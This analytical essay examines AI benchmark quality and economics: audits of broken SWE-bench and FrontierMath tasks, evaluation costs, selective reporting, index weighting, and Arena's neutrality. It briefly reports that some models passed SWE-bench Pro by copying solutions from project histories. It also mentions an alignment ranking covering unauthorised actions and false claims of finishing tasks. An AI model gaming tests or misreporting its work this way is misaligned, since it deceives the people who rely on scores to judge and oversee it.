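OpenAI had already tried once to repair SWE-bench, which came out in 2023. It hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and the 500 they approved became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too.

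The engineers looked only at tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% they found faulty amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. A model that failed those 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%, so the best model, at 80.9%, had almost no room for legitimate improvement. OpenAI had curated the test itself, and the faults remained for 18 months before it found them. It presumably paid for both the first review and the audit. It gives no cost, but the first review required 5,097 individual assessments and the audit at least 828. If each took an hour of an engineer's time at $100, which is only a guess, the first review cost about $510,000 and the audit about $83,000.

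OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI test with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, as a replacement. Other organisations were also moving to it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety explains that it adopted the test for its public dashboard. But the day after OpenAI's announcement, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. A commenter on the post described auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had reported this to the maintainers and received no reply.

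In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation after five months. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

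The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, since the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count and 105 by the second. Tests that accept incomplete fixes would explain some of these passes, and remembered answers might explain others.

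In this case the faults remained for at least the eight months in which scores were climbing. OpenAI, a user of the benchmark, found them, apparently at its own expense. One very large user can have enough at stake to pay for a public good alone, so this case does not necessarily contradict the prediction of underinvestment. OpenAI uses such scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Smaller users with the same complaint had to rely on the maintainers to respond.

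FrontierMath is the only one of the three cases where the maintainer found and corrected the errors and kept the test going. Epoch AI had mathematicians review every problem before release, then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human mathematicians checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development, but Epoch AI doesn't say in its account of the update who paid for the repair.

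The errors had remained in the main set for about 15 months and in the hardest part for about 11, judging by the completion dates on systems-analysis.ru. The final count was about eight times what the earlier sample had suggested. The two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of error, but a maker's own spot check is evidently weak evidence that a test is sound.

After errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems were fixed, scores rose across the board but the order of the models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which repeats Epoch AI's announcements. A customer who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics would have lost little by using the faulty version, but it would have misled someone who wanted to know how close models were to solving every problem.

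AI has made this kind of checking cheaper. OpenAI's agents found most of the broken tasks that its engineers did, and Epoch AI's AI-assisted review caught far more than its human spot check. This weakens the argument of Ansari and colleagues, who hold that demand for paid human work on evaluation and similar tasks will never end. In their model, the stock of knowledge that makes AI reliable wears out at a rate δ, and the long-run share of all labour that goes into renewing it is

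γδ / [γδ + (1 − a)(r + δ)]

where γ is how strongly output depends on that stock, a is capital's weight in production and r is the discount rate. With γ = 0.05, a = 1/3, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, values picked for illustration, the share is 5.7%, within the 5–7% that they estimate. It is above zero whenever δ is. But the model assumes that people do all the renewing. If AI agents take over most of it, upkeep can remain necessary without employing many people.

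Some tests have no answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 open problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. While a problem remains unsolved, there is no solution to leak. Each problem still has to be translated into Lean correctly. Epoch AI had an AI translate 18 of them and warns that errors may remain. Nobody has a comparable automatic check for answers about commercial contracts.

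### What it costs to run a test

After Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, it had to retest older models before anyone could compare them with new ones on the corrected problems. Every repair adds the cost of retesting to the cost of the fix itself. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collected the following figures in April 2026. The ranges reflect differences between models and harnesses.

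| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | One agent on all the customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software repairs | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on all the general-assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

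PaperBench estimates that the agent being tested uses about $400 of paid model access per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. A second AI model marks the work for $66 per paper, which adds $1,320, and most of the remaining cost is for renting computer chips. Marking with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, which is more than the agent costs. These estimates assume that the agent also runs on o1, so a run with a newer model could cost much more or less.

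The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking that runs agents in shared harnesses, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks once each. But a single run is poor evidence of an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, the success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000. The leaderboard has paused tests of new models while it works on reliability.

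Testers can save a lot on simple quizzes by asking fewer questions. Researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%, because most questions add little information once a model has answered a few well-chosen ones. Agent tests can be cut only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 before the rankings become unreliable, because each task is long and its outcome varies. Spending more on the agent doesn't reliably raise its score. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

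A $40,000 evaluation adds less than 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $50 million or more to train a model. A PaperBench study of six models with three runs each would cost a university group about $171,000. Evaluations are therefore often hardest to afford for the people who have the least reason to exaggerate a model's abilities.

Several groups also pay for the same run. A developer, an academic team, an auditor and a journalist may each test the same model on the same benchmark and publish only a percentage. At $9,500 a run, four PaperBench runs cost $38,000. A detailed public log of the first run might give the other three groups most of what they need without running the benchmark again. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends a common format for such logs, Every Eval Ever, which its own writers use. A shared log is less useful to an auditor who doubts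 that the first tester ran the benchmark honestly, because the auditor will still have to pay to repeat at least some of the runs.

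## Whether several firms can supply benchmarks in competition

People who see benchmarks as products expect suppliers of AI tests to check one another's results and the better tests to win the customers. Car reviews work in a similar way, since several magazines test the same new car and a reader who distrusts one can buy another. In most markets people would call this duplication competition, though it looks like waste when an auditor and a journalist each pay to repeat a test that a developer has already run.

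Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A supplier can shut out people who don't pay.
2. Several suppliers can offer tests that serve as substitutes for one another.
3. Buyers can tell a good test from a bad one.
4. Rivalry between suppliers therefore makes tests better.

### Charging for a test

The first premise holds for private test runs but not for published rankings, which anyone can repeat. Suppliers can also charge for the analysis around a score. Artificial Analysis publishes its Intelligence Index scores for free. It released a limited version of its 2025 year-end report on the state of AI and kept the full version for subscribers.

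The free ranking advertises the company's paid reports. The company therefore has a reason to keep the ranking accurate, because a discredited one would sell few reports, but it also has a separate incentive to keep it newsworthy.

### The pull towards a common test

A developer that switches to another benchmark can no longer compare its results with those of developers still using the old one. Benchmarks therefore have what economists call a network effect, meaning that, like telephones, they are more valuable to each user when more people use them.

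If ten developers each report one model's score on the same test, customers can compare 45 pairs of models (10 × 9 / 2). If the developers split evenly between two tests, customers can compare only 20 pairs, and if each uses its own test, they can't compare any. Since no developer wants to switch first, an old test can stay in use long after its faults are well known and a more accurate one is available.

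MMLU, the multiple-choice test from 2020, has benefited from this. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) used it to compare open and closed models because it was among the oldest tests and so allowed consistent comparison over time, while conceding that it was an incomplete measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tracks 56 benchmarks across 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Seven of the releases reported MMLU and another reported its successor, MMLU-Pro. BBQ is an equally clear leader in the smaller field of social bias. Three of the releases reported it, two as their only bias benchmark and the third alongside one other.

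Researchers also reinforce the advantage of popular benchmarks. For the industry part of its sample, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in five developers' release reports and kept only those cited in at least two, because a benchmark cited in only one might be a one-off choice. This filter is sensible for an auditor with limited time, but it means that a benchmark must already be popular to be included in this kind of audit.

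The pull to use what everyone else uses is weaker for benchmarks than for telephones, though. A developer can report a dozen tests at once, so it can add a new one without giving up the old. Leading benchmarks also saturate, which gives new ones a chance that a rival telephone network would rarely get. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 were from the previous three years. Some new benchmarks also gain authority by using a familiar name, as MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Pro did.

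An independent tester can also overcome the network effect by running a new benchmark on every important model. Customers then have their 45 comparisons on the first day, even if no developer has adopted the test. The tester needs money and access to the models, but doesn't need ten competitors to agree. The weak point of the second premise is therefore less serious where a well-funded tester exists. Competition then shifts from single benchmarks to the indexes that combine them.

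### Benchmarks in 139 model announcements

The most detailed evidence on how far developers share tests comes from Baack and colleagues' study of 2025 releases. They chose 11 developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, because they ranked high on Chatbot Arena and had models listed as notable in Stanford's AI Index for 2025. The researchers went through the 139 announcements by hand and recorded every benchmark the companies named, finding at least one for 112 of the models.

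Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. About 17 were used by six or more developers. AIME 2025, a set of school contest problems, was the most frequent, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If companies chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both cite AIME 2025 about 22% of the time.

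Many developers report the same few benchmarks, but a great many other benchmarks are each reported by only a few developers. Use also varies by region. GPQA Diamond ranked first in use among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found Indian models hard to compare with foreign ones, because the two groups of developers tend to report different tests.

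Most of the 146 benchmarks that only one of the eleven companies used were somebody else's tests rather than ones the company wrote to flatter itself. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had made, wholly or partly, and then used on its own models. Even if no other developer used them, they would make up only a quarter of the 146.

The companies certainly publish results from different tests, and most of these results can't be compared with those in a rival's announcement. Whether that counts as selective reporting depends on what the term means. The study can't establish that the companies ran other tests and hid bad results, because a researcher would have to know which tests each company ran and left out.

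Some of the tail has innocent explanations. The study covers image, audio and video models as well as text models, and a speech recognition test is relevant to few announcements. Benchmarks from late 2025 had little time to spread. The study also excludes model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, where a company may report tests that its blog post omits. This omission matters most for safety. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, potential harm or resistance to attack, but companies report some such results elsewhere, as the BBQ scores show.

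Developers can mislead customers by choosing which scores to publish, even if every published score is correct. Suppose a model is as good as its rivals on average, but its margin over them varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points. If its developer runs five tests and publishes the best three, the model will appear to lead by 2.8 points on average. If the developer can choose the best three of 20, the apparent lead grows to 7.3 points. With more tests available, developers can therefore exaggerate their models' performance more, unless someone else decides which tests count.

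### Whether buyers can judge a test

Buyers have trouble judging a benchmark's quality even after using it. A law firm that chose a model because it scored 83% on a contract test may never find out whether the score was right. If the model makes mistakes, the cause could be the firm's unusual contracts, its harness or the way its lawyers word their requests. Economists call such products credence goods, and some car repairs and medical treatments are also examples.

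The firm could check, but if the true figure were 75%, it would need to mark about 120 of the model's answers before the 8-point difference exceeded two standard errors. By then its lawyers would have written and marked a private test more than half as long as the original. Many companies seem to do something like this. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with people who work with AI about how they use benchmarks. The coding of the interviews has 33 entries for internal tests and 34 for external or industry-standard ones. It also has 76 entries for problems with existing benchmarks and only 14 for areas with enough of them.

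Buyers who run their own tests don't have to rely on a supplier's honesty, but they usually keep the results inside the company, so other customers don't learn which public scores were wrong.

Public criticism of a benchmark doesn't always reduce its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of this test in their data came after that report. Timing explains some of this, because the test was new and nearly half the year remained. Even so, the mentions show no sign of the drop one would expect if buyers knew about the faulty questions and cared about them.

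The risk of losing its reputation can keep a benchmark supplier honest if somebody is likely to catch a bad test. Suppose a testing company expects $5 million in future profits and could earn an extra $300,000 by secretly favouring one developer. If discovery would destroy the business, favouring the developer would lose money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 6%. That chance may well be higher than 6% on an open benchmark, where outsiders can check every item, but it could be much lower when the content is private.

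Outside ratings could give benchmark suppliers more to gain or lose from the quality of their work. *BetterBench* (2024) assesses benchmarks against a checklist, so customers can compare quality without reading the questions. Such ratings let buyers judge part of a credence good, provided that the checklist covers the faults that matter, since a benchmark with excellent documentation can still have a wrong answer key.

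### How an index revision changed a ranking

Artificial Analysis runs several benchmarks on each model and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. In September 2026 the company revised the index twice in less than a week, changing the ranking of models that had not changed.

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 series, 1–3 September | 66 | 61 | 0 |
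| 4.2, 4 September | 57 | 55 | 4 |
| 4.3, by 9 September | 53 | 53 | 6 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is a model from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol are from OpenAI. Only some of these figures come directly from Artificial Analysis. The company gave Fable 5.1 its 66 on 1 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and its announcement of version 4.3 gives Fable 5.1 and Astra 53 each. The company has updated its page on Astra, but the programmer Simon Willison quoted the original on his weblog, which put Astra at 61, five points behind Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis announced that Fable 5.1 was first and Astra second, 4 points above Sol. The totals of 57 and 55 are secondhand, since the announcement does not include them.

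On 3 September, OpenAI's new flagship scored no higher on the index than its predecessor and slightly lower than Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Six days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the OpenAI model in joint first place, ahead of Muse Spark by 53 to 48.

The company said it revised the index because models had saturated some of the older tests, newer tests came closer to real work, and private items made the index harder to game. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two tests of office work, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, and version 4.3 raised it to 45%. The company said it had earlier held back changes to keep the index stable while developers were launching major models, but leading models were now improving too fast to wait.

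The scores support the claim about saturation. Fable 5.1 had reached 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The test made up 10% of the index, so the remaining 8.6 points could add less than one point to a model's index. Version 4.3 replaced it with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. That change alone lowered the model's index by 3.9 points.

Astra scored 59.1% on the new test, 7.1 points ahead of Fable 5.1. The test has a weight of 10%, so this lead is worth 0.7 points in the index. Astra gained another 0.7 points over Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, which has the same weight, by scoring 33.2% to Fable 5.1's 26.2%. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The company rounds the index to whole numbers, so two models tied at 53 can be almost a full point apart. Doubling the weight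 of Terminal-Bench could put Astra alone in first place, and doubling the weight of AA-Briefcase could put Fable 5.1 there instead.

The category weights didn't change between versions 4.2 and 4.3, so the last step came from replacing two tests that together made up 15% of the index. Choosing tests is the same kind of decision as choosing weights, because a test outside the index has a weight of zero.

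Some of the movement has other causes. With version 4.2, the company also corrected an answer key and recalibrated two rating scales. With version 4.3, it switched Terminal-Bench to a different harness, according to its announcement as reposted by The Code. The scoring rule within a single test also affects the result. Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA, which gives an agent partial credit for each objective it completes. Astra scored 68.5% on this test, but would have scored 41.6% if only fully completed tasks counted.

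Both revisions helped Astra, and the first came a day after OpenAI began releasing it. Nothing in Artificial Analysis's announcements suggests that OpenAI was involved in the revisions, and the company had helped Anthropic test Fable 5.1 before its release. But readers can't tell whether Artificial Analysis chose its new tests before or after seeing how the leading models did on them. It could easily settle the matter by publishing its next set of weights before testing the next models.

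The revisions also make the index a poor record of progress. When version 4.0 came out in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By June, Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with 60, Artificial Analysis reported. Comparing only January's 50 with September's 53 would suggest that models had barely improved. The category weights changed too. The four categories had equal weights in January's version and weights of 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% in September's. They are equal again in version 5.0, which Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists in an entry he added on 1 November.

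### Weights as a contract

A benchmark's weights influence what developers improve, much as a large commission on printers and a small one on ink lead a shop's staff to sell a lot of printers. Haupt and colleagues treat the weights as a contract between the tester and the developer, using a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built for employers and employees. The tester announces the weights, and the developer then decides what to improve, knowing that each improvement costs money and that the score is partly luck.

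For a test with one item, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is what an improvement on the item is worth to society, x is how readily the developer can improve, s is the noise in the score, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. The weight should be close to w if improvement is easy and the score is reliable. It should be lower if the score is mostly noise, because a high weight would make the developer bear a lot of risk for little useful work. For many items, the formula becomes v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where the matrix M describes how effort on one item also helps others, and Σ describes the noise in each item's score and how that noise is correlated across items.

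Suppose the contract test has two parts. Finding clauses is worth 1 to society and is easy to improve (x = 4). Spotting conflicts between clauses is worth 3 but is harder to improve (x = 1). Suppose also that r and s are both 1 and that work on one part doesn't help the other. The formula then gives weights of 0.8 for finding clauses and 1.5 for spotting conflicts. The table compares these weights with two other choices. The gain to society is the value of the improvements minus the developer's costs and risk, and the developer's gain is its expected score minus the same costs and risk.

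| Weight on finding clauses | Weight on spotting conflicts | Gain to society | Gain to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.85 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.63 | 3.38 |

Equal weights do fairly well here. If the developer can persuade the tester to weight the easy part three times as heavily as the hard part, the developer's gain more than triples compared with the best weights, while society's gain falls by more than half. The developer doesn't need to see any questions in advance or cheat in any other way.

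A developer can get the same result by influencing which questions go into the test. If it persuades the tester to write 150 questions about finding clauses and 50 about conflicts, a plain average again counts the easy part three times as much. Few readers would notice, since every question has equal weight. *Optimal Aggregation Mechanisms for AI Benchmarking and Platinum Benchmarks* warns that plain averages encourage too much work on trivial, socially irrelevant or noisy items. It proposes certifying "platinum items", which measure something useful precisely and which developers can improve on with comparatively little effort.

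The differences in cost can be large. Haupt and colleagues estimated what it would cost to improve a 4-billion-parameter model by 10% on individual items from several older multiple-choice tests. An item near the cheap end cost $385, one in the middle $4,200 and one near the expensive end about $36,000. A plain average counts all three improvements equally. The dollar amounts don't carry over to the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

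The formula also needs a value for the weights, w, which can't be found by measuring the model. Haupt and colleagues took theirs from a survey of 1,500 workers about the tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with. With those weights, every mathematics item in their comparison did worse than at least one general-knowledge item. They note that consumers, students or scientists might want something else. A hospital and a law firm would choose different weights, so no single index can suit both. This is one of the better arguments for having several suppliers.

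The best weights also depend on what a test is for. The formula gives less weight to abilities that are hard to improve, which makes sense if the test is meant to guide developers' work. But a law firm that wants to know which model reads contracts best today has no reason to give an ability less weight because it was hard to improve.

### What suppliers compete for

Haupt and colleagues extend their model to two developers competing for the best score, and the formula keeps the same form. They don't extend it to several testers, a case they describe as unresolved because benchmarks would compete for submissions while developers looked for weights that favored their models.

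Whether competition improves tests depends on whom the testers are trying to please. It rewards accuracy when testers compete for readers who can recognise a good test, but it may not when they compete for developers who will take part and advertise the result. An accurate general test has only one winner, so most developers have little reason to mention it in a press release, whereas ten narrower tests can have ten winners. One would expect such a market to produce the long tail that Baack and colleagues found, although the innocent explanations could also account for it.

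Some evidence suggests that competition encourages firms to maintain their benchmarks. Artificial Analysis replaced tests in its index three times in nine months, while developers were still quoting MMLU more than five years after its release. A firm that sells reports on the newest models needs an index that can still distinguish between them, so it has a direct reason to pay for upkeep. But one company's record can't establish that competition led to the replacements, since demand from its own customers would have the same effect.

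Competition is most likely to work for tests of particular trades. Lawyers can read a sample of contract questions and see whether they resemble real work, which makes quality easier to judge. The network effect is also weaker, because a law firm needs comparable scores only for the few models it might buy. Some companies already supply such tests. Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, wrote the 657 private tasks in AutomationBench-AA, which cover finance, sales, customer support and other departments. Surge AI wrote GDP.pdf, which has 1,275 marking criteria for questions about long professional documents.

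Some trades will be too small to support one good test, let alone several competing ones. If a good test costs $1 million, 5,000 buyers could pay $200 each, but 100 specialised law firms would have to pay $10,000 each.

Relying on a single test would be risky even if everyone could agree on it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a long-standing worry that researchers overfit to their benchmarks, building models that do better on the test than on the task in general. If all developers train for the same test, their scores rise together. The scores may still rank the models correctly, but customers will overestimate all of them.

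A second test can expose this. Suppose five models score about 90% on the popular contract test, but on a new test of equal difficulty four score about 85% and the fifth 60%. The fifth model's developer has probably trained it too narrowly. The new test is useful even if no developer ever advertises a score on it, and the argument from network effects does not account for this. But its supplier may struggle to earn money from the warning, because every law firm can use it for free.

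## Neutrality: who pays for the test and who owns it

A tester that can't sell warnings to law firms may instead sell services to the developers it tests. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, has built a large business this way, and several of its customers compete for first place on its leaderboard.

### Three conditions

A neutral tester has to meet three conditions:

1. Independence: nobody who owns or runs the test gains or loses by who wins.
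2. Equal access: every developer gets the same number of attempts, the same knowledge of the test and the same data from it.
3. Fixed rules: the tester decides how to run the test, score it and publish the scores before seeing any results.

A tester can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If OpenAI wrote the contract test, published every question and announced the scoring rule a year ahead, its rivals would have equal access and the rules would be fixed, but OpenAI would still want to win. A professor with no interest in any AI company would be independent, but she might change the scoring weights after seeing the scores because the result looked odd to her.

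A tester can also favour a customer without being dishonest. In the contract test, the decision about whether to count four unanswered questions as failures was enough to move the score from 79% to 80.6%. A tester who would rather not upset a customer can make a dozen such decisions in the customer's favour and sincerely believe each one is right.

The main sources of money put pressure on different conditions.

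| Who pays | What they want | Condition under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers being tested | High scores, and feedback that improves their models | Independence, since an unhappy customer can leave; equal access, if paying brings more tests or data |
| Readers | Help in choosing a model | Fixed rules, since a new ranking attracts more attention than an old one |
| Investors | Growth, and success for the other companies they own | Independence, if those companies include developers |
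| Donors | Better tests, publicity or a say in what gets tested | Independence, if the donor is a developer |
| Buyers of training data | Better models | Independence, since a customer's high score advertises the data; equal access, if the same people write the data and the test |

Readers put the least pressure on independence, but they seldom pay much. Developers have far more money and more use for detailed results.

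### Arena's route from a student project to a company

The voting site Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, funded at first by grants and donations. *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, lists Google's data-science site Kaggle, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Together AI as donors. So even as an academic project, Chatbot Arena took money from a company whose models it ranked.

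The project incorporated in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). When announcing the company, LMArena, as it then called itself, promised that the leaderboard would never be biased towards any provider and admitted that it hadn't fully worked out a business model. In May, it raised $100 million from a group led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm.

In September 2025, LMArena began selling developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its visitors' feedback, with samples of the data and agreed delivery dates. It said that the public leaderboard would stay free and that it would treat all released models alike, whatever its commercial interests. According to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the market research firm Sacra, the charges depend on how many votes and prompts a customer uses.

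| Date | Annualised sales | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | None yet | $100 million | $600 million |
| January 2026 | $30 million (December) | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | | |
| October 2026 | | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

The first valuation comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). The January figures come from an LMArena press release (2026), and the June figure comes from chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos in *$100M in eight months*. For October, UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* relays a TechCrunch report, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* gives the same numbers.

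An annualised figure scales recent sales up to a full year, so $100 million corresponds to about $8.3 million a month. It doesn't mean Arena has earned $100 million. The January press release calls its own figure a "consumption run rate", which suggests customers pay for what they use and can buy less if they are unhappy.

The same press release names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that work with Arena, and Roof and Drew of The Information list all three as customers, along with Microsoft. Arena also shares investors with companies on its leaderboard. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October investment. Lightspeed had also led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI.

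Arena therefore falls short on independence, although it has a commercial reason to be fair, since it needs a good reputation. In October 2026 it added an alignment ranking, which covers faults such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary list, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Neither UA.News nor IT之家 suggests that OpenAI's business with Arena affected the order. But readers who know about that business may wonder whether it did, and they can't fully check, because Arena publishes its ranking code and only a fraction of its data.

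### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The most detailed criticism of Arena concerns equal access, and most of its data come from before Arena became a company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The team also collected 5,800 battles (Arena's term for head-to-head votes) between January and March 2025. They traced unnamed models to their makers using the models' answers about their own identity.

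Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few battles. The critics therefore also had a stake in the outcome, but others can check much of the evidence.

Developers could test unreleased models on Arena under false names, see the scores privately and withdraw any model they chose. Singh and colleagues traced 27 of these models to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories. Arena itself had counted more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025.

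Some developers also received much more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. They based these estimates on each developer's share of the battles because they couldn't see what data Arena or the developers had stored. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3% on any day.

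Battles are valuable to developers because they reveal visitors' questions. A developer that serves its own model receives every question put to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data. About 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January, so a developer with one month's questions has some of the next month's test.

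To find out how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. Each version received the same amount of training. They compared each one with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
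|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's widely quoted 112% gain is a rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26.4 percentage points. The MMLU score fell slightly, so the training seems to have taught the model to suit Arena's questions without making it better overall.

If human voters had reacted as GPT-4o did, the gain would be about 200 points on Arena's scale. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain on the real leaderboard. The objection is fair because, although ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's for ordinary models, the match might be worse for a model trained on this kind of question. The experiment shows that the data are useful, but not how much they would raise a leading model's score.

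### Why the best of many tries looks too good

If a developer enters ten identical copies of one model, the copies will get different scores because different visitors vote on each one. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will usually be above the model's true level.

For N equally good variants whose scores have a standard error σ, the expected value of the highest score is

true level + a(N) × σ

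The factor a(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.85 for three tries, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Most of the gain comes from the first few tries.

A rough value for σ follows from the rating formula. Between two evenly matched models, one extra rating point raises the expected share of votes by about 0.144 percentage points. After 1,000 votes the share has a standard error of 1.58 percentage points, which corresponds to 1.58 / 0.144, or about 11 rating points. This ignores ties and treats the opponents' ratings as known. Expected inflation in rating points is then:

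| Votes for each variant | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

A 22-point lead means winning about 53 votes in 100, a difference few visitors would notice, but a gap that small can still affect rank. Cohere entered two identical copies of its model Aya Vision 8B, and they scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

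Arena replied that the error ranges of these two scores overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is true, since two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average with errors of this size. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the higher score exploits this noise.

Real variants are not identical, and Arena has a better point here. It argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is what a good benchmark should do. Suppose the true levels of 27 variants vary with a standard deviation τ of 20 points, and σ is 11. The gain in the published score then divides into two parts:

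- Real difference: a(N) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²) = 35 points
- Luck: a(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²) = 11 points

Most of the 46-point gain is then real, at least as judged by Arena's visitors. The 11 points that come from luck make the ranking less accurate. The other 35 raise a question of equal access, because a rival with equally good researchers gets none of them if it enters only one variant.

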